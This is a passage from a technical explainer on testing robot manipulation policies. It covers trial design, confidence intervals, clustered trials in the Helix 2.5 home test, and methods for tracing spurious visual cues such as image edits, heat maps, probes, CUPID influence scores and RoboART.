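Next, the tester marks 20 starting positions for the mug and uses all of them in every condition, so that the new mat doesn't happen to get the harder ones. At each position, the tester should run the conditions in random order, because gripper pads wear down, the sun moves, and the person resetting the scene gets better at it. If all the old-mat trials took place in the morning and all the new-mat trials in the afternoon, the comparison would mix these changes with the effect of the mat. Remounting a camera before every trial is impractical, so the tester can group trials with the same camera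 placement into short blocks, run the blocks in random order, and return to the unchanged scene between them.

When the test compares two policies, the person who scores the trials should not know which one is running. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) gave their evaluators only the network address of each policy. The scorer can still see the mat, so the success rule has to leave little to judgement. "The mug stands upright in the rack within 60 seconds" is better than "the robot puts the mug away". Before the first trial, the tester should write down the rule and decide how to count a trial that a person stops for safety.

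The tester records the type of each failure, which a success rate leaves out. If the robot fluently carries out a different task, it may be following a shortcut. A missed grasp points to a poor estimate of position, and a stall may mean that the scene was unfamiliar to the policy. Unsafe contact needs its own category because it can rule out a policy regardless of its success rate. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several VLAs on the same 100 demonstrations of closing a laptop and tested each 25 times. G0.5 never succeeded, and in 24 trials it touched and lowered the lid but did not get it halfway down. MolmoAct2 got the lid nearly closed in 24 trials but fully closed in only seven, so the two policies need different repairs.

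### What twenty trials can show

Suppose the robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials with the usual mat and in 14 of 20 with a new one. The observed rates are 90% and 70%, but the true rates, which would emerge over thousands of trials, could be quite different. A Clopper-Pearson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a count of $k$ successes in $n$ trials. Its ends, $p_L$ and $p_U$, solve

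$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025.$$

If the true rate were $p_L$, a result at least as good as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time, and if it were $p_U$, a result at least as poor would occur 2.5% of the time. Intervals made this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of experiments. The last two rows of the table are examples NVIDIA published with its RoboLab benchmark.

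| Trials | Observed success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 45.7% to 88.1% |
| 20 | 90% | 68.3% to 98.8% |
| 70 | 90% | 80.5% to 95.9% |
| 1,030 | 90% | 88.0% to 91.8% |

The intervals for the two mats overlap from 68.3% to 88.1%, so both true rates could be 80%. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, though. With 90 and 78 successes out of 100 trials each, the intervals also overlap slightly, but Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 3% that chance would produce so large a gap. For 18 and 14 successes out of 20, the same test gives 24%. The new mat may well lower the success rate, but these trials are poor evidence that it does. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 90% to 70% at the usual 5% level, the tester needs about 62 trials with each mat.

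A measured success rate of 0% is still uncertain, and the uncertainty depends on the number of trials. Nguyen and colleagues report a success rate of 0.0%, with a standard error of 0.0, for a policy called LingBot-VLA v2 on a drawer task with a two-armed robot. The evaluators stopped after one trial for safety and scored the other 24 as failures. At 95% confidence, zero successes in 25 real trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to 13.7%, but zero in one trial is compatible with a rate of up to 97.5%. The safety stop is a good reason to reject the policy for this task, but it doesn't measure the policy's success rate.

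### Matched starts and early stopping

Matching the starting positions allows a more sensitive test. The tester sets aside the positions where both trials ended the same way and looks at those where the outcome changed. If the mat has no effect, a change from success to failure is as likely as the reverse. Suppose the robot succeeds from 18 positions with the usual mat and from 12 with the new one, and all six changes are from success to failure. If the mat had no effect, six changes would all go the same way with probability $2\times(1/2)^6$, or 3.1%. A test that ignores the matching gives 6.5% for the same totals. With 18 and 14 successes, the lowest possible probability is 12.5%, which occurs when only four outcomes change and all four go from success to failure, so a tester with those totals still needs more trials.

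Running more trials because a result is nearly significant, then testing again, invalidates an ordinary significance test because each extra test adds another opportunity for a false positive. If two policies are equally good and the tester applies a 5% test after each of five equal batches, stopping at the first positive result, the risk of a false positive rises to about 14%.

Snyder and colleagues developed a test called STEP that lets the tester check the results after every pair of trials. The tester first sets an acceptable risk of a false finding and a maximum number of trials. The test then uses only the number of pairs completed and the number of successes on each side to determine whether to continue or to stop and declare one side better. Snyder and colleagues choose the stopping points so that the total risk of a false finding over the whole experiment stays within the limit.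 If the evidence is still weak at the maximum, the test ends without a verdict.

STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential methods. It can compare two policies or one policy in two environments, so it also suits the question about the mat. But the three numbers it uses do not show which successes came from the same starting position, so matching the starting positions does not improve the test. STEP also assumes that successive trials are independent.

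Testing many factors also raises the chance of a false finding. A tester who compares eight altered conditions with the unchanged scene, each at the 5% significance level, has roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm. Using a 0.6% level for each comparison brings the overall risk back to about 5%, but detecting a real effect then takes more trials.

### Ranking factors by the harm they do

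Ranking factors by how much they harm a physical robot's performance takes more data than a single comparison. Suppose the true success rate is 70% with a new mat and 60% with a shifted camera. With 20 trials of each, the difference between the observed rates has a standard error of 15 percentage points. The order will be reversed about one time in five, and the two will tie about one time in ten. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes nine times as many trials, or 180 per factor.

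A ranking of which changes most affect a policy also applies only to the amounts of change that the tester chose. Xie and colleagues' 2023 ranking agreed between a simulator and a physical arm, but their policies predate the current VLAs. The most detailed rankings for VLAs come from simulated tests such as LIBERO-Plus, where changes to the camera position and the arm's starting pose reduce performance the most. A builder can use those results to decide what to test first at the intended site.

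The large physical evaluations of 2025 and 2026 were designed to rank policies, and the whole scene changes from one comparison to the next. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to vary the camera angle or the object's position alone, and they see smaller, targeted tests as a complement to their own.

### Blind comparisons in many places

In RoboArena, evaluators at seven universities used the same type of robot arm to compare seven generalist policies. For each comparison, a central server picked two policies at random. The evaluator arranged a scene, wrote an instruction and ran both policies in turn from closely matched starting conditions. The evaluator then gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, said which was better and explained why.

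A standard way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy an ability $\theta$ and sets the probability that evaluators prefer policy A to policy B at

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}.$$

If A's ability exceeds B's by 1, evaluators should prefer A about 73% of the time. This calculation assumes the same conditions for every comparison, but a task that is far too hard for both policies provides little evidence of which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore added terms for the task's difficulty and for how well each policy suits the task.

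To check the ranking from 612 paired comparisons, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The paired ranking agreed with this full comparison better than the ranking from a conventional test, in which each policy ran 44 times on 17 fixed tasks. This is partly because the full comparison used the same scenes and tasks as the pairs.

Some members of the group had built policies that were being tested, so blinding was important. But even blinded evaluators regularly gave two policies the same progress score and still preferred one, for instance because it moved more swiftly or confidently. If neither policy makes progress, an evaluator could therefore prefer one that moves smoothly towards the wrong object over one that searches hesitantly for the right one.

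RoboColosseum used the same idea on a larger scale. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, paid operators ran 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including offices, libraries, homes, food courts and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China. They tested five VLAs and three general-purpose AI models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without training any of them for the tasks. No system succeeded in more than 13% of trials in any of six task categories. Across all systems, success fell from 30.7% on the tasks people rated easiest to 0.4% on those they rated hardest.

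The same policies did much better in the part of the study where Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned them on 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded at the test site with the same robot. There, π0.5 succeeded in 84.0% of trials on the Franka arm and 93.6% on a two-armed robot. A policy that relies on the appearance of the local table could do well in such a test. On the Franka arm, π0.5 ranked first of the five VLAs after fine-tuning but last in the varied scenes. Across three types of robot, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from −0.40 to 0.20. The comparison covers only five policies, and the two parts used different tasks and starting models, so it does not show that local cues alone caused these changes in ranking. The changes are still a good reason not to choose a policy for many sites by its score at the site where its demonstrations were recorded.

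Nguyen and colleagues also checked how much the ranking depended on the choice of sites. They repeatedly split the sites into two halves, keeping each site's trials together, and ranked the systems separately in each half. About 85% of pairs of systems came out in the same order in both halves for the Franka arm and the two-armed robot, but only 59% did for a low-cost arm called SO-101, where chance would give 50%. Some of the researchers had built MolmoAct2, which had the best estimated score of the five VLAs in all six categories, though the evaluators did not know which system they were running.

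### Helix 2.5 in thirty homes

A robot for private homes will have to work in rooms that nobody has recorded. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that most demonstrations show robots fine-tuned for specific tasks in specific settings, and advises against assuming that their skills transfer to other settings unless this has been shown. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, published a test of such transfer on 17 September 2026. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where its robot did chores without new training.

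Figure first trained the robot's model, Helix 2.5, on Index, the company's collection of recordings of human behaviour. It then fine-tuned the model separately for three chores, using data from places other than the test homes. The resulting policy for each chore stayed the same in all 30 homes. The robot worked with the sofas, beds and folding surfaces already in the homes, while Figure supplied toys, towels and bedding that were absent from the fine-tuning data. An AI model and then a person had checked that data for these objects. As described, the check did not cover Index, so similar objects may have appeared there.

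Figure set the scoring rules in advance and evaluated the trials blind, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). To succeed at tidying, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with a limit of one minute per toy. It had three minutes per towel to bring the four corners within about an inch of one another. For the bed, it had to move two pillows and both corners of the duvet into the top third of the bed and smooth the duvet. A trial counted as a failure if the robot left the chore unfinished or a person intervened for safety.

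The company compared this model with one that had the same design and fine-tuning data but had not learned from Index. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum, reproduces the counts from Figure's chart.

| Chore | With Index | Without Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidying toys | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
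| Making the bed | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives 9% for the model without Index, but 35 of 420 is 8.3%. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that these are the company's own figures, without independent peer review. Adcock also posted four hours of video, but that is only about 34 seconds for each of the 420 trials, so at normal speed it probably shows only some of them.

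Success rates for whole chores are hard to compare across chores. If success with each item were independent of the others, a 40% success rate at putting away 14 toys would mean about 94% per toy, and a 62% rate for four towels would mean about 89% per towel. The robot may therefore handle single toys more reliably than single towels, although its tidying score is much lower.

The test is good evidence that the policies can do these chores in homes that contributed no data, since a policy that depended on one particular sofa or lamp would have failed in most of them. Measuring how much the change of home affected the success rate would require a comparable rate from the places where Figure recorded its fine-tuning data. If the robot succeeds 60% of the time there, the change hardly matters, but if it succeeds 95% of the time, the change accounts for most of the failures.

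The totals also do not show which cues the policies used. Furniture, light, floor, bedding and room layout all changed together from one home to the next, so any of them could have caused a given failure. Successes do not identify the cues either. Most beds stand with the headboard against a wall, and a policy that finds the top of the bed by looking for the wall could succeed in all 30 homes and fail when the bed stands in the middle of a room. Each chore also had its own policy, so the scene could not have triggered the wrong chore, as it did with the spoon and the Coke can. The gain from Index could come from less reliance on background cues, better grasping or better recovery after mistakes, and an overall success rate cannot separate these.

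### Why 420 trials count for fewer

If the 420 trials were independent, the 95% interval around 56.4% would extend about 4.7 percentage points on either side. But they took place in only 30 homes, an average of 14 per home, and trials in the same home share the same lighting, furniture and narrow passages. If the robot cannot reach the far side of a bed on the first attempt, it will probably fail on the second too.

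Suppose, as an extreme case, that the robot succeeded in all 14 trials in each of 17 homes and failed in all 14 in each of the other 13. It would have 238 successes, almost exactly the reported number. The repeat trials in each home would have added no information, so the company would in effect have a sample of 30. The interval for 17 successes out of 30 runs from 37% to 75%.

The real situation probably lies between these extremes. Let $m$ be the number of trials per home and $\rho$ the correlation between the outcomes of two trials in the same home, which is 0 if the home makes no difference and 1 in the extreme case. The effective number of independent trials is then approximately

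$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With $n=420$, $m=14$ and a correlation of 0.1, the 420 trials give as much information as about 183 independent ones, and the margin grows from 4.7 to about 7.2 points. With a correlation of 0.3, they give as much as about 86, and the margin is 10.5 points. The formula is only approximate, because it treats the three chores alike and assumes the same number of trials in every home, and 140 trials per chore cannot be divided equally among 30 homes. Estimating the correlation requires the results for each home. With those results, an analyst can also repeatedly draw whole homes at random, with replacement, and recompute the success rate each time to see how much it varies.

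The model that learned from Index keeps its advantage after this correction. Even in the extreme case, chance would be unlikely to produce success in 17 homes for one model and in two or three for the other. The 56% figure is much less certain as a forecast for the next home. More trials in the same homes would reduce that uncertainty only a little, so a company with a fixed budget learns more by testing in additional homes. Homes outside the Bay Area may also differ in ways that no analysis of these 30 could reveal.

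### The average or the worst condition

A person who buys a household robot uses it in one home, so an average over 30 homes is a poor guide to how well it will work there. In the extreme case above, the robot would always succeed in 17 homes and always fail in the other 13. Averages over tasks have the same weakness. After fine-tuning, LingBot-VLA v2 averaged 40.8% on the Franka arm in RoboColosseum, but it opened a drawer in all 25 trials and never put a marker in its holder.

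The choice between average and worst condition depends on what failures cost and how often each condition occurs. If condition $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of the robot's work, the success rate there is $p_i$ and a failure costs $c_i$, the expected cost per task is

$$\sum_i w_i\,(1-p_i)\,c_i.$$

Suppose policy A puts mugs away correctly 95% of the time in daylight and 60% in the evening, while policy B succeeds 88% of the time in both. If 10% of tasks are in the evening, A fails 85 times in 1,000 tasks and B fails 120 times, so A is better if all failures are equally serious. But suppose an evening failure is ten times as serious as a daytime one, because nobody is there to clear up the broken mug before someone steps on it. A's 45 daytime and 40 evening failures then count as much as 445 daytime failures, compared with 228 for B. With 10% of tasks in the evening, B is better whenever an evening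 failure is more than 2.25 times as serious as a daytime one. If all failures are equally serious, B is better once more than 20% of tasks are in the evening.

The average is therefore a reasonable basis for accepting a policy when failures do little harm and are easy to notice, and the tester knows how often each condition will occur. If a failure can injure someone, or if the mix of conditions is unknown, the policy should have to meet a minimum in every listed condition. Some failures are also more serious than others, since a stall only wastes time but fetching the wrong medicine could poison a patient. A tester who records only success or failure cannot tell which of two policies with the same success rate is more dangerous.

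Judging a policy by its worst condition can mislead, because a condition can look bad by chance when it has few trials. If a policy's true success rate is 90% in each of ten conditions, and each condition has 20 trials, the worst result will be 16 successes or fewer about three times out of four. The tester should therefore run fresh trials in the apparently worst condition before rejecting the policy or trying to repair it.

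Proving that a serious error is rare takes far more trials than most teams can run. To show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 90% of the time in one condition, a team needs 29 trials in a row without a failure. To show with the same confidence that the robot fetches the wrong bottle less than once in 1,000 deliveries, the team needs about 3,000 trials without that error in each condition. For errors that serious, it is more practical to add a check that does not depend on the policy, such as scanning the bottle's barcode before the robot hands it over.

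## Tracing a failure to the cue behind it

A failed test is evidence that a change in the scene affected the robot, but it often doesn't show which cue the policy was using. To find the cue, an engineer can edit the camera image and measure how the policy's output changes, examine the network's internal values, or trace the failed behaviour back to particular demonstrations.

### Editing the image and measuring the action

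The easiest method needs no robot. The engineer makes two copies of a recorded camera image, replaces only the background in one and changes only the target in the other, then runs the policy on all three images. The movement the policy outputs should hardly change when the background is replaced, but it should change when the target does.

Suppose two policies output the same gripper movement for a picture of a mug on a mat. Each policy is then given two altered copies of the picture. One copy changes the mat's colour. The other places the mug 10 cm further left, so the gripper should move 10 cm less to the right. The invented numbers give each movement in centimetres right, forward and up.

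| Image | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (8, 0, −3) | (8, 0, −3) |
| New mat | (5, 4, −3) | (8, 1, −3) |
| Mug 10 cm further left | (6, 0, −3) | (−1, 0, −3) |

With $x$ as the original image, a simple summary is the ratio of the nuisance effect to the task effect:

$$r=\frac{\lVert\pi(x_{\text{new mat}})-\pi(x)\rVert}{\lVert\pi(x_{\text{moved mug}})-\pi(x)\rVert}.$$

The new mat shifts policy A's movement by (−3, 4, 0), a distance of 5 cm, and the moved mug shifts it by 2 cm. The ratio of the mat's effect to the mug's is therefore 2.5. Policy B's ratio is 1/9, or about 0.11. Both policies would reach the mug in the original scene, but A responds more to the mat than to the mug.

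The ratio depends on the size of the edits, since moving the mug 20 cm would roughly double B's task effect. Two policies can therefore be compared only on the same edits, and the engineer should report both distances as well as the ratio. Many policies also start from random noise when they compute a movement, so their output varies even when the image stays the same. *ActGaze* (2026) scores an image region by how much removing it changes the policy's error on the demonstrated action. It keeps the noise, the robot's state and the instruction the same when calculating the error with and without the region.

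A shift in one predicted movement may not affect whether the robot completes the task, because the robot looks again and can correct itself. *Beyond Appearance Shifts* (2026) therefore uses the outcome of the whole task as its main measure and the change in action as supporting evidence. It separates edits that preserve the task, which should leave success almost unchanged, from edits that change the task, after which the robot should stop completing the original one. A low score on the original task after an edit that changes the task is a good sign, but it doesn't show that the robot did the new task.

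### When the edit itself is the problem

A black rectangle over the background is as unfamiliar to the policy as the blacked-out cameras in LIBERO-Plus, so the action may change because of the rectangle rather than the missing information. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, discuss this problem as "missingness bias". Their remedy relies on the vision transformer, a common type of image network that cuts the picture into patches, turns each into a vector called a token, and can run with some tokens missing. They delete one of 196 tokens at a time and record how far the network's confidence in the right answer falls. They then divide the average effect of tokens outside the object's box by the average effect of those inside. A ratio above 1 means that the surroundings matter more per patch than the object.

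They tested this on image classifiers, and deleting one patch at a time has a weakness that would matter for robots. A white wall fills dozens of patches, so it stays visible after any one is deleted, and each patch appears unimportant. *ActGaze* similarly warns that other regions, or another camera, may compensate for what an edit removes. A policy may therefore use a cue even if its action doesn't change after the edit. The engineer should remove the cue from every camera view and try several replacements, preferably including photographs of real backgrounds. If all the replacements shift the action in the same way, the shift is less likely to come from the artificial look of one edit.

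In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) covered parts of the image throughout simulated runs, filling them with surrounding background, black or a mosaic. Painting background over the target object lowered π0.5's average success by 76 points and OpenVLA-OFT's by 60. OpenVLA's success fell more when the robot's own body was hidden this way (69 points) than when the target was (48). Covering the background lowered average success for every model they tested. This is evidence that the policies use the surroundings, but it does not show whether they rely on a spurious cue, such as the usual wallpaper, or on useful information about the layout.

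### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most. The quickest kind to make uses attention weights, which determine how a transformer mixes information from different tokens. A program averages the weights that connect the action output to each image patch. These weights show where information could flow, but later layers may cancel out what a heavily weighted patch contributes.

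Gradient maps instead measure how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each part of the input. They can mislead when the output has levelled off. If a policy's score for an action is $F=\min(1,2z)$, where $z$ is the strength of some cue, the gradient at $z=1$ is zero, although removing the cue would lower the score from 1 to 0. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) reduces this problem by averaging the gradients over a series of interpolated inputs, while holding the chosen action sequence fixed. In the example, the gradient is 2 over the first half of the range from $z=0$ to $z=1$ and 0 over the second, so the average is 1, which equals the cue's full effect.

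Plausible-looking maps are weak evidence. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which some methods produced convincing maps even for networks with random, untrained parameters. Results from Shi and colleagues show how attention could falsely reassure an engineer. On LIBERO's long tasks, OpenVLA's most-attended patch lay on the robot or a relevant object 96% of the time, yet covering the background reduced the model's average success. Its attention as a whole was less reassuring, since about 41% fell outside the robot and relevant objects.

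In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a slower type of map by intervening on the image. They blur random sets of patches, 100 times for each image, and measure how far the predicted action moves. A patch scores highly if the action tends to move a lot when the blur includes it. To compare these maps with attention, they edited nuisance regions and checked whether the map changed more when the action changed more. Across three kinds of edit, the correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for their maps and 0.49 to 0.64 for attention. The comparison is somewhat biased towards their method, because its maps are built from changes in the action. One map takes about five seconds, compared with 0.08 seconds for an ordinary prediction, so the method suits analysis after a failure better than monitoring during a run.

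Zhang and colleagues also calculate the share of the most important patches that lie in nuisance regions. Across 41 simulated tasks, each run with five random seeds, this share had a correlation of −0.77 with π0.5's success rate, the strongest result among the five cut-offs they tried for "most important". The correlation doesn't show that background cues caused the failures, because the tasks ranged from trained ones to ones with entirely new objects and motions, and novelty could both scatter the important patches and lower success.

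The measure also misses some spurious cues. Zhang and colleagues count table surfaces as relevant regions because they support the objects, so a policy that followed the tablecloth could score well. Camera angle and lighting have no region, so the measure cannot detect a policy's reliance on them. When a mug is in its usual place, a map also cannot distinguish a policy that recognises the mug from one that attends to that place.

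### What a probe can read

A probe is a small classifier that tries to read a factor from the policy's internal values. The engineer runs the policy on images with known mat colours, saves the vector $h$ that some layer produces for each, and fits a rule such as

$$\text{blue if } w^\top h+b>0,\ \text{otherwise white}.$$

If the rule works on new images, the layer contains information about the colour. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which probes read object properties and spatial relations from OpenVLA, but they point out that a model may not use the information it contains. Suppose $h$ contains one number for the mug's position and one for the mat's colour, and the output layer multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 0. A probe would read the colour perfectly, although the colour has no effect on the movement. A probe can also fail when the information is present, since a simple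 rule can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

Finding out what the policy uses requires changing something inside it. Shi and colleagues did this by blocking attention between parts of π0.5. In this network, information first passes between the image and the instruction, and the network then generates a movement from the result. The table gives success rates as percentages of 200 runs for each group of LIBERO tasks.

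| Blocked connection | Long tasks | Different goals | Different positions | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| Image to action | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Text to action | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| Image–text exchange | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| Text to action and image–text exchange | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |

In the last row, the instruction cannot affect the movement. π0.5 still completed 71.5% of the long tasks, so the picture was usually enough to identify the task. This agrees with the blank-instruction tests in LIBERO-Plus. Success fell to 10.5% on the ten tasks that share one scene but have different goals, about what a policy would achieve by always doing the same task. π0.5's success therefore depends on the instruction when the picture doesn't identify the task.

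The zero for long tasks in the fourth row needs a different explanation. The policy had more information with only the exchange blocked than with both connections blocked, but it did much worse. Blocking only the exchange had probably put the network into a state it could not handle, as a black rectangle can. Shi and colleagues therefore warn against equating failures under such blocking with failures in unfamiliar surroundings.

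### From failed runs back to demonstrations

The methods so far look for a cue in the image or in the network. Influence estimation instead looks for the demonstrations that made the robot act as it did. The direct method is to remove each demonstration in turn, retrain the policy and test it again, but 120 demonstrations would require 120 retrainings and many more physical trials. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) approximates the result from a single trained policy and a modest number of test runs.

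Take a training step in which the demonstrator performed action $a$ in state $s$, and a test step in which the robot performed $a'$ in $s'$. The influence of the first on the second is

$$\Psi_a=-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')^\top\,\mathcal H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(s,a).$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters and $\ell$ is its training error. Giving the training step more weight would shift the parameters to reduce the error on that step, and the matrix $\mathcal H$ accounts for how strongly the rest of the data limits that shift. The formula estimates whether the shift would make the robot's test action more or less likely. For the type of policy in these experiments, Agia and colleagues replace the probability and the training error with a related quantity that is easier to calculate.

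An action isn't good or bad in itself, so the method then brings in the outcome. With $m$ test runs $\tau_i$ of $T$ steps each, and $R(\tau_i)$ equal to 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, the score of demonstration $\xi$ is

$$\Psi(\xi)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{R(\tau_i)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau_i}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a.$$

Suppose a demonstration's influence, summed and divided by $T$, is 0.6 in a failed run and 0.2 in a successful one. Its score is (−0.6 + 0.2)/2 = −0.2, so the method predicts that removing the demonstration would help.

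### The bookshelf experiment

Agia and colleagues tested this on the book-pulling task from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, using a physical Franka arm with one camera. When another book lies on the target, the arm must pull vertically to keep the upper book from falling. The table shows how the 120 demonstrations paired each motion with a background.

| Demonstrations | Book on top | Background | Motion |
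|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | no | white | horizontal |
| 20 | yes | white | vertical |
| 40 | yes | dark | vertical |

Of the demonstrations on a white background, 75% showed the horizontal pull. The researchers tested the policy only on white, with small changes in the number and positions of the other books. It succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44%). It often pulled horizontally despite the book on top, which then fell.

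CUPID gave low scores to demonstrations of the horizontal pull on white. The researchers used the scores to filter out half of the demonstrations, then trained a new policy on the more balanced set that remained. The new policy succeeded in 84% of trials. If the original and new policies succeeded in 11 and 21 of 25 trials, Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 0.7% that chance would produce so large a gap. The test accounts for chance variation between trials but not for variation between training runs.

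A competing method, Demo-SCORE, trains a classifier to distinguish the states in successful runs from those in failed ones, then keeps the demonstrations that look like success. The classifier appears to have separated the runs by whether a book was stacked on the target, since runs failed with a book on top and succeeded when the target was alone. The background was white in every run, and a factor that never varies can't distinguish success from failure, even if it causes the failures. Filtering by the stacked book would make the problem worse, because it would remove the 20 demonstrations of a vertical pull on a white background, and the background would then predict the motion perfectly.

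CUPID avoided the mistake because it traced the wrong motion to the demonstrations the policy had learned it from. But CUPID only ranks demonstrations, and all 60 demonstrations of the horizontal pull had a white background and no book on top, so the ranking alone cannot show which of these properties the policy was using. Editing an image could identify the cue. If darkening only the white background in a picture with a stacked book switched the predicted motion from horizontal to vertical, the background would be the cue.

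The scores also depend on the test runs. The 60 demonstrations presumably helped whenever the target was alone, so they could have ranked as valuable if few test runs had included stacked books. The scores are noisy when there are few runs. In simulation, the ranking settled after 25 to 50 runs on two tasks and 50 to 100 on a harder one. Computing the scores for a full dataset takes about as much computation as training the policy, and the method does not determine how many demonstrations to remove.

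Influence estimates can help even when the camera shows nothing unusual. In another physical task, the arm had to move a bin under a shelf. It slid the bin in 80 demonstrations and lifted the bin into place first in 40. Agia and colleagues then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed. Demo-SCORE could not run because it needs some successes to compare with the failures. Policies trained on data chosen by CUPID succeeded in 84 to 88% of trials.

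### Searching for harmful changes automatically

All the edits described so far test cues that somebody already suspected. Detect, the tool Chen and colleagues used to edit faces when testing a glasses classifier, finds candidate cues automatically. It uses gradients to rank an image generator's internal settings by their effect on the classifier's output, then changes the most influential ones separately. An image-and-text model labels the changes that shift the output strongly as relevant or irrelevant to the task, and Detect records the irrelevant ones as spurious. It adjusts the relevant ones gradually until the classifier's answer flips, which produces borderline test images. Chen and colleagues applied Detect to image classification and detection, not to robots. A robot version would need a generator trained on similar scenes, and its results would depend on which changes the image-and-text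 model labels as relevant.

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, developed a search for robot policies called RoboART. A person still chooses the factors, but the program edits the images and predicts the damage. An image generator makes changes such as "add a person close to the table" to pictures from the start of ordinary runs. It produces four versions of each, and an image-and-text model picks the best or rejects them all. RoboART then measures how far the policy's internal vector for the edited picture lies from its vectors for ordinary pictures. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the picture counts as anomalous. The predicted success rate is

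$$\text{predicted success}=1-\frac{\text{anomalous edited pictures}}{\text{all edited pictures}}.$$

RoboART sets the threshold from the policy's known success rate. If the policy succeeds 65% of the time under ordinary conditions, RoboART picks a threshold that flags about 35% of ordinary pictures. If it then flags 90 of 100 pictures with a certain change, it predicts that the policy will succeed 10% of the time with that change.

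The researchers checked the predictions in more than 500 trials on a physical arm, with two grasping policies and twelve changes in lighting, table colour, nearby objects, a person's presence and table height. The predicted success rates differed from the measured ones by an average of 10 percentage points for the first policy and 19 for the second. The predicted and measured rankings of the changes had correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, respectively. Surprisingly, raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres reduced the first policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference.

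This is accurate enough to decide which physical tests to run first. The edited pictures still have flaws, such as shadows that don't move with the light and added objects whose shape differs between the two cameras. RoboART also cannot detect a change that isn't visible in the image, such as the bin's altered weight.

An anomaly score can miss a spurious cue because it measures how unfamiliar an image is to the policy, and the cue can be entirely familiar. In the bookshelf task, the arm pulled the wrong way when there was a stacked book on a white background. The policy's training included 20 demonstrations of that scene, so an image of it might not have counted as anomalous.

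## Choosing and altering training data so that the cues come apart

Shortcuts come from correlations in the training data, so the most direct remedy is to change the data. This takes the least work before anyone has recorded a demonstration.

### Planning the recordings

A team planning its training data lists the tasks and every nuisance factor that will vary where the robot works. It can vary a nuisance factor within every task, so that the factor gives no clue to the right task, or keep it the same throughout. Because no team can vary everything, Xing and colleagues recommend fixing the factors that are unimportant or hard to vary and systematically varying the rest. By their account, the developers of π0.5 fixed the tasks and varied other conditions, while the developers of Gemini Robotics, Google's VLA, fixed the environments and the type of robot. These examples fit the advice but don't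 test it, because those teams' models and budgets also differed from those of other teams.

Holding a factor fixed in the training data is safe only if it stays the same when the robot is deployed. The order of recording also matters, for the same reason as the order of test trials. Switching tasks in random order every few demonstrations keeps daylight and unnoticed changes from becoming cues for the task.

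### A full grid and its cheaper substitutes

If a robot must fetch any of four objects from any of four tables, there are 16 combinations of object and table. In general, $N$ factors with $k$ values each give $k^N$ combinations, so five factors with four values each give 1,024. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether a policy trained on a small share of the combinations can handle the rest.

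Their "L" design covers all the objects on one table and a single object on all the tables. The "stair" alternates between changing the object and changing the table, giving objects 1 and 2 on table 1, objects 2 and 3 on table 2, and so on. The "diagonal" pairs each table with a different object. Gao and colleagues measure effort by counting how often someone has to change a factor, so a new table with a new object counts as two changes. The table below gives this count for the four-by-four case, using the order that needs the fewest changes and counting the initial set-up as two. The normalised mutual information between table and object is calculated for an equal number of demonstrations of each recorded combination.

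| Design | Combinations | Changes | Normalised mutual information | Tables with more than one object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 16 | 17 | 0 | 4 |
| L | 7 | 8 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Stair | 7 | 8 | 0.56 | 3 |
| Diagonal | 4 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

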